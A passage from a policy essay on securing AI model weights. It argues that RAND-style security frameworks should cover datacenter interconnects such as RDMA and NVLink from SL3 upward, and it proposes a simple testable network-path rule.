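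RAND's requirement for independent layers of defence has a similar problem. Developers need two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each must hold even if all the others fail. A developer might count InfiniBand partitions as one layer and remote keys as another, but if the adapter enforces both, a single flaw in it could defeat them both. An assessor who didn't know that the adapter performs both checks would have no reason to object.

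Buyers are in a weaker position than auditors. A company that rents a cluster usually can't inspect the provider's switches, and some providers have configured their partitions badly. If no framework contains a requirement that the customer can quote in the contract, the customer has to know enough to write its own requirement.

Leaving out the interconnect seems sensible at SL1 and SL2, where easier attacks deserve nearly all the attention. It is harder to justify from SL3 upwards. At that level RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access, perhaps as employees, and an employee's ordinary account can be enough to start an RDMA attack.

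A framework could cover the interconnect without naming any technology, using a one-sentence rule that a machine with no permission to read the weights must have no network path to memory that holds them. An auditor could test the rule by trying to connect from such a machine to a weight server, and a customer could require the same test in a contract. The rule would cover both RDMA and NVLink, and would still apply if another technology replaced them.
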